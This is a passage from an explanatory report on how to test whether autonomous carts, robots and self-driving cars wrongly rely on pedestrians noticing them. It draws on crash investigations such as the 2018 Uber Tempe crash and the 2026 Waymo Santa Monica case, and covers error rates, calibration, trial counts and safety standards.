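| Contact | Contact | Contact | The planner needs people to react, or the machine was going too fast for what it could see |

With a gap of 5 metres, the cart in the earlier example passes if the person reacts within a second, but fails the test in which the person never notices it.

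The last row of the table often involves a blocked view. Suppose a rack hides the side aisle until the cart is 2 metres from the crossing point. If the cart approaches at 2 metres a second, with a half-second delay and the same gentle braking, it is still moving at 1.4 metres a second when it reaches that point. It could stop in time only if it approached at 1.56 metres a second or less. A better awareness estimate would not help, because the cart can't detect the worker until it is too late to stop.

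Some contacts are unavoidable, such as when someone steps sideways into a cart already beside them. Testers should count these separately, along with cases where the person walks into a stopped cart.

The test can also catch failures unrelated to noticing. If testers at the bottling plant had put a dummy under the forklift's raised forks and pulled the plastic away, the forks would probably have come down on it too.

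### Crash records as test cases

Crash reports often give the positions and speeds a tester needs. The most detailed one for an automated vehicle is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk.

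The radar on Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had added a one-second delay before braking to prevent needless emergency stops. It didn't alert the operator in the driver's seat until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

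The design relied on the operator to notice an emergency and brake. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A never-notices test of this car would therefore need both an operator and a pedestrian who don't react.

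Volvo ran a similar test after the crash. It simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle, in all of which she walked in a straight line and the driver did nothing. In 17 of them, Volvo's emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so a real car might have done worse.

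The investigators could not determine whether the woman had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. She could have seen the headlights when the radar first detected her, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her perception and judgment. Video shows her looking towards the car about a second before it hit her. A has-seen state would have become true at that moment, when the car was about 18 metres away and needed about 26 metres to stop at the hardest braking its software allowed.

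In the official 2026 case, too, nobody has established what the pedestrian knew. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, a nine-year-old got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. She crossed quickly between that car and the one in front, both stopped in a queue, and an empty Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. The account has no information on whether she had seen the Waymo, although the way she crossed suggests that she had not.

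The car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour (27 kilometres an hour). Cota-Robles (2026), in *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica*, reports Waymo's statement that the car braked to 6 miles an hour before contact, and that a human driver would not have braked as fast. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at less than about 15.9 miles an hour would have stopped before reaching the child, because that braking removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, here 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is about 15.9. The speed limit rose from 15 to 25 miles an hour about 12 metres before the crash site.

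In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Even a perfect awareness estimator could not have judged whether the child had noticed the car while the queue of cars hid her. Testers can check for appropriate caution by having a child-sized dummy run out from each gap in a queue of parked cars.

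The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) describes another useful scenario, which it calls the multiple-threat crossing. One vehicle stops for a pedestrian, and a second vehicle in the next lane hits her as she walks out from in front of the first. Her behaviour is reasonable because she has noticed the first vehicle and it has given way. A machine in the second lane could easily mistake her confident walk for a sign that she has noticed it too.

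Records of delivery robots are usually less detailed. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that an Uber Eats robot hit a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane in October 2025 and broke his collarbone, but it doesn't say whether he had noticed the robot. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize* quotes a police report of a campus robot that changed direction abruptly, knocked a woman over and then reversed towards her again. She might have been knocked over even if she had noticed it.

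Crash records are a good source of test scenarios, but they can't show how often a system wrongly infers that someone has noticed it, because they leave out encounters in which an unaware person avoided a crash by luck.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

The never-notices test shows whether a machine relies on people noticing it. If it does, its designers need to know how often it misjudges whether someone has noticed it, and in which direction.

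Suppose three estimators face the same 1,000 workers, of whom 900 have noticed the cart and 100 have not.

| Estimator | Overall accuracy | Unaware workers scored as aware | Share of "aware" scores that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "aware" | 90% | 100 of 100 | 10% |
| A | 95% | 40 of 100 | 4.3% |
| B | 90.8% | 2 of 100 | 0.25% |

Estimator A is the most accurate but makes 20 times as many false-aware errors as B. B is less accurate because it classifies 90 aware workers as unaware, which makes the cart slow down 90 times. An estimator that always answered "aware" would be almost as accurate as B, but it would endanger every unaware worker.

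The third column is the false-aware rate, which testers should measure only among people who are truly unaware. The fourth column, the share of "aware" scores that are wrong, also depends on the workplace. If B moves to a corner where half of the workers are unaware, its false-aware rate stays at 2 per cent, but the share of its "aware" scores that are wrong rises about ninefold, to 2.2 per cent. The threshold of 0.002 from the earlier example applies to this share, so a result from one site can't show that the cart is safe at another.

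To measure collisions caused by wrong estimates, testers can run each scenario twice, once with the estimator's real output and once with the estimate set to zero. If a collision happens only in the first run, the estimate caused it.

### Calibration

An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 90 per cent of the workers it scores at 90 per cent have noticed the cart. To check this, testers group workers with similar scores and count how many in each group had noticed it.

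| Score | Cases | Aware, if calibrated | Aware, as found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 104 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 450 | 430 |
| 0.998 | 300 | 299.4 | 297 |

In this invented example, the scores for the middle group are too high, since only 86 per cent were aware. The error in the bottom row looks smaller but matters more. Three of its 300 workers, or 1 per cent, were unaware, five times the share the score implies. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 per cent.

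Errors in labeling who was aware also matter most in that row. If the questions or button presses researchers use to label awareness record one aware person in 100 as unaware, those errors alone would produce about three "unaware" workers in 300.

A score can be well calibrated on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose a cart gives 1,000 workers a score of 0.90, and 900 of them have noticed it. If 100 of the 1,000 are on phone calls and only 45 of those have noticed, the score is right overall but far too high for callers. Calibration also doesn't make a score useful. If three in ten workers at a corner have noticed the cart, software that gives every worker there a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which workers have noticed.

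### How many trials

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the largest failure probability that remains reasonably possible after n trials without a failure. It is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.002 |
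|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | about 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | about 2,400 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | about 3,150 |

To show that no more than 0.002 of a cart's "aware" scores are wrong, testers therefore need about 1,500 people whom the cart scored as aware, and must confirm that every one had noticed it. The stricter threshold of 0.00002 requires 150,000 such people.

Testers need a separate sample to measure the false-aware rate. In the earlier comparison of policies, an estimator that recognised half of the aware workers had to misclassify fewer than one unaware worker in 2,300. To show that it meets this limit, testers would have to run it on about 6,900 unaware people without a single error. If one worker in ten is unaware, they would have to observe about 69,000 workers to find that many.

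Repeated trials with the same people count for less, because someone whose habits fool the estimator once will probably fool it again. With m trials for each person, the number of trials is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones, where r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If 15 workers do 100 trials each and r is 0.1, the 1,500 trials are worth about 138, and the upper bound rises from 0.002 to about 0.022.

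When testers change the software after a failure, the count of successes starts again from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the system.

### Controllability and the 20-trial rule

ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, gives car makers a formal way to count people's reactions as reducing risk. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm in time. This last factor, called controllability, can cover pedestrians as well as the driver.

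| Class | Who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | At least 99% of people |
| C2 | At least 90% |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% |

The class affects how much safety work the manufacturer has to do. A hazard that could kill someone in an everyday situation gets level D, the strictest, if it is in class C3, level C if it is in C2, and level B if it is in C1. Assuming that most pedestrians will see the car and get out of its way can therefore lower the requirement by two levels.

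As evidence for class C2, the standard accepts a test in which 20 valid trials all succeed. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/20, or 15 per cent, so the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that at least 85 per cent of people can cope, which is less than the 90 per cent in the class definition. Showing 99 per cent for class C1 would take about 300 people without a failure, and the standard acknowledges that a test that large may not be practical.

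A test that requires twenty successes can reveal a gross problem, such as a fault that half of drivers can't handle. It can't show that the cart meets its threshold of 0.002, because twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of 15 per cent, which is 75 times higher. Participants also usually know that something is about to happen. A pedestrian who hasn't noticed a car has no control over the outcome, however quick her reactions, so if 12 in 100 haven't noticed it, the hazard belongs in class C3 even if the other 88 always escape.

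### What standards say about being seen

ISO 26262 covers faults, but a cart that mistakes a glance for awareness may be working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault, including those caused by limits in what software can perceive and by foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for testing to reduce both known and unknown hazards. A test in which the person never notices the machine can reveal a previously unknown hazard.

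UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to directly addressing reliance on being noticed. Its third edition appeared in 2023. According to ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard assumes operation without human supervision and covers interactions with pedestrians. A manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. According to UL, the standard sets criteria for judging the argument and requires a log of hazards, but doesn't prescribe a design process. Companies may use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but don't have to.

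UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* gives an example in which the vehicle avoids pedestrians by manoeuvring around them, or by stopping if it can't. The vehicle does both itself, so the argument doesn't depend on pedestrians noticing it. Another example from the scope, which GlobalSpec reproduces, is a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire and moves without regard to normal traffic. Such a crowd is a good approximation of people who never notice the car.

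A company could still claim that pedestrians will notice its vehicle, but an assessor could then ask for evidence. Assessors may vary in how hard they press for it. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a main contributor to the standard, the assessor must be independent but can work for the same company.

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, ranks safer design first among ways of reducing risk, then guards and protective devices, and last information for users. A flashing light on a cart belongs in the last group because it helps only people who see it. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, requires vehicles to detect people in their path and stop. Testers check this with two cylinders, one about the size of a person's leg and one about the size of a body lying on the floor. The cylinders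 can't notice the truck, so it can't pass by relying on being seen. They also don't move, so a pass doesn't show that the truck would stop for someone walking into its path.

Service robots have their own standard, UL 3300, which UL (2020) introduced for robots that serve, inform or entertain people. Its requirements account for who the users are and where the robot works.

Rules for road vehicles treat braking tests and advice on communication separately. NHTSA's 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid touching test dummies, including a child-sized one that runs out from behind parked cars. ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 23735), a 2025 specification, gives design guidance on how automated vehicles should communicate visually with people outside, including how to combine displays with the vehicle's movement. Following it wouldn't show that any particular pedestrian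 had looked. Companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA, which is how the Santa Monica investigation began.

Advice to human drivers is less consistent. NRSPP (2025), an Australian road-safety partnership, tells drivers to make sure other road users have noticed them, and says eye contact and gestures are easier below 30 kilometres an hour. ANSI's *UL Solutions Offers Safety Information to Prevent Forklift and Pedestrian Accidents* (2022) tells warehouse forklift drivers to sound the horn at corners and always give pedestrians right of way. A cart that follows the forklift advice sounds a warning, then gives way whether or not anyone heard it.

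### People who know they are in a test

In the 93 staged encounters, Roth and colleagues told some pedestrians to face forward and not look at the car, so these pedestrians knew it was coming. The recordings therefore show how people act when asked to seem unaware, and an estimator that recognises this behaviour may not recognise someone who has not noticed a car.

Staged behaviour is also tidier than natural behaviour. People told to look at a car turn their heads and keep looking, while a commuter may glance for a fraction of a second. An estimator tested on staged looks will probably make more false-unaware errors with natural ones. It may also make more false-aware errors, because real streets have many other things to look at in the same direction.

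Natural behaviour is harder to label. Researchers can film a warehouse aisle for a month and learn how often people look, slow down or walk on, but the film doesn't show what they noticed. It helps to stop workers after they cross and ask whether they noticed the machine, although some will have forgotten and others will say yes to seem careful.

One compromise is to hide the test's purpose. Researchers could ask people to pick items from shelves for a study of labels, send a soft, slow cart past once, and then ask whether they noticed it. That question gives the purpose away, so each person can be surprised only once, and 1,500 surprise trials take 1,500 people. The pilots described earlier were less likely to miss an event once they had met a problem, so testing the same people repeatedly would overestimate how often people notice the cart.

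Testing with a dummy avoids the danger, and it also avoids the labelling problem because a dummy is certainly unaware. Testers could turn its head and body to match recordings of people who looked at something and missed it, such as the drivers who missed the brake light. The share of runs in which the cart scores the dummy as aware would then estimate the false-aware rate for that kind of look. Measuring how common such looks are would require observing natural behaviour.

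### Who takes part

Volunteers for robot studies are often students, who are young, healthy and used to technology. Several other groups need separate results:

- Children are short enough for a parked car or a pallet to hide them, and they may run. Software that assumes adult proportions will also misjudge their distance.
- Blind people and deaf people may not give the response that the machine is waiting for, and a blind person may miss a quiet machine altogether.
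- People on phones include callers as well as people who are texting. NRSPP also warns about noise-cancelling headphones.
- Wheelchair users sit lower than the people in most training images, and their arms move differently.
- People unused to robots may notice a cart and have no idea that it will turn.

Autistic pedestrians also belong on the list, because a machine may be less able to predict what they will do from where they look. *Mind the Gap* compared 12 autistic adults with 41 others who used a gamepad to cross a simulated road between self-driving cars. The autistic group started crossing later and collided more often, by an estimated difference of about one crossing in five. They crossed just as fast once they started, and the researchers found no difference between the groups in where they looked.

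An estimator based on gaze would probably have given both groups similar scores, correctly indicating that both had noticed the cars. The groups differed in when they then chose to cross. The comparison is weak evidence about autism itself, because the autistic participants averaged 38 years old and the others 21, and age may explain part of the difference. All participants also knew that the cars were automated, and they were told to cross as soon as possible. But a cart that assumed people who had noticed it would cross at a safe time would have been wrong more often for one group.

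Each group needs its own sample. If 1,500 people complete a test without a failure and 15 of them are blind, the upper bound on the failure rate for blind people is 3/15, or 20 per cent. Few companies could find 1,500 blind volunteers, and even fewer could do it again after every software update.

Showing that a machine stops for someone who never reacts takes far less testing than showing that it can safely rely on being noticed, because the result depends on its sensors and brakes instead of on what each person notices. Testers still have to check that the sensors detect a child, a wheelchair user or a person with a white cane, from every direction and in poor light. Once the machine detects them, it can use the same stopping distance for all of them.
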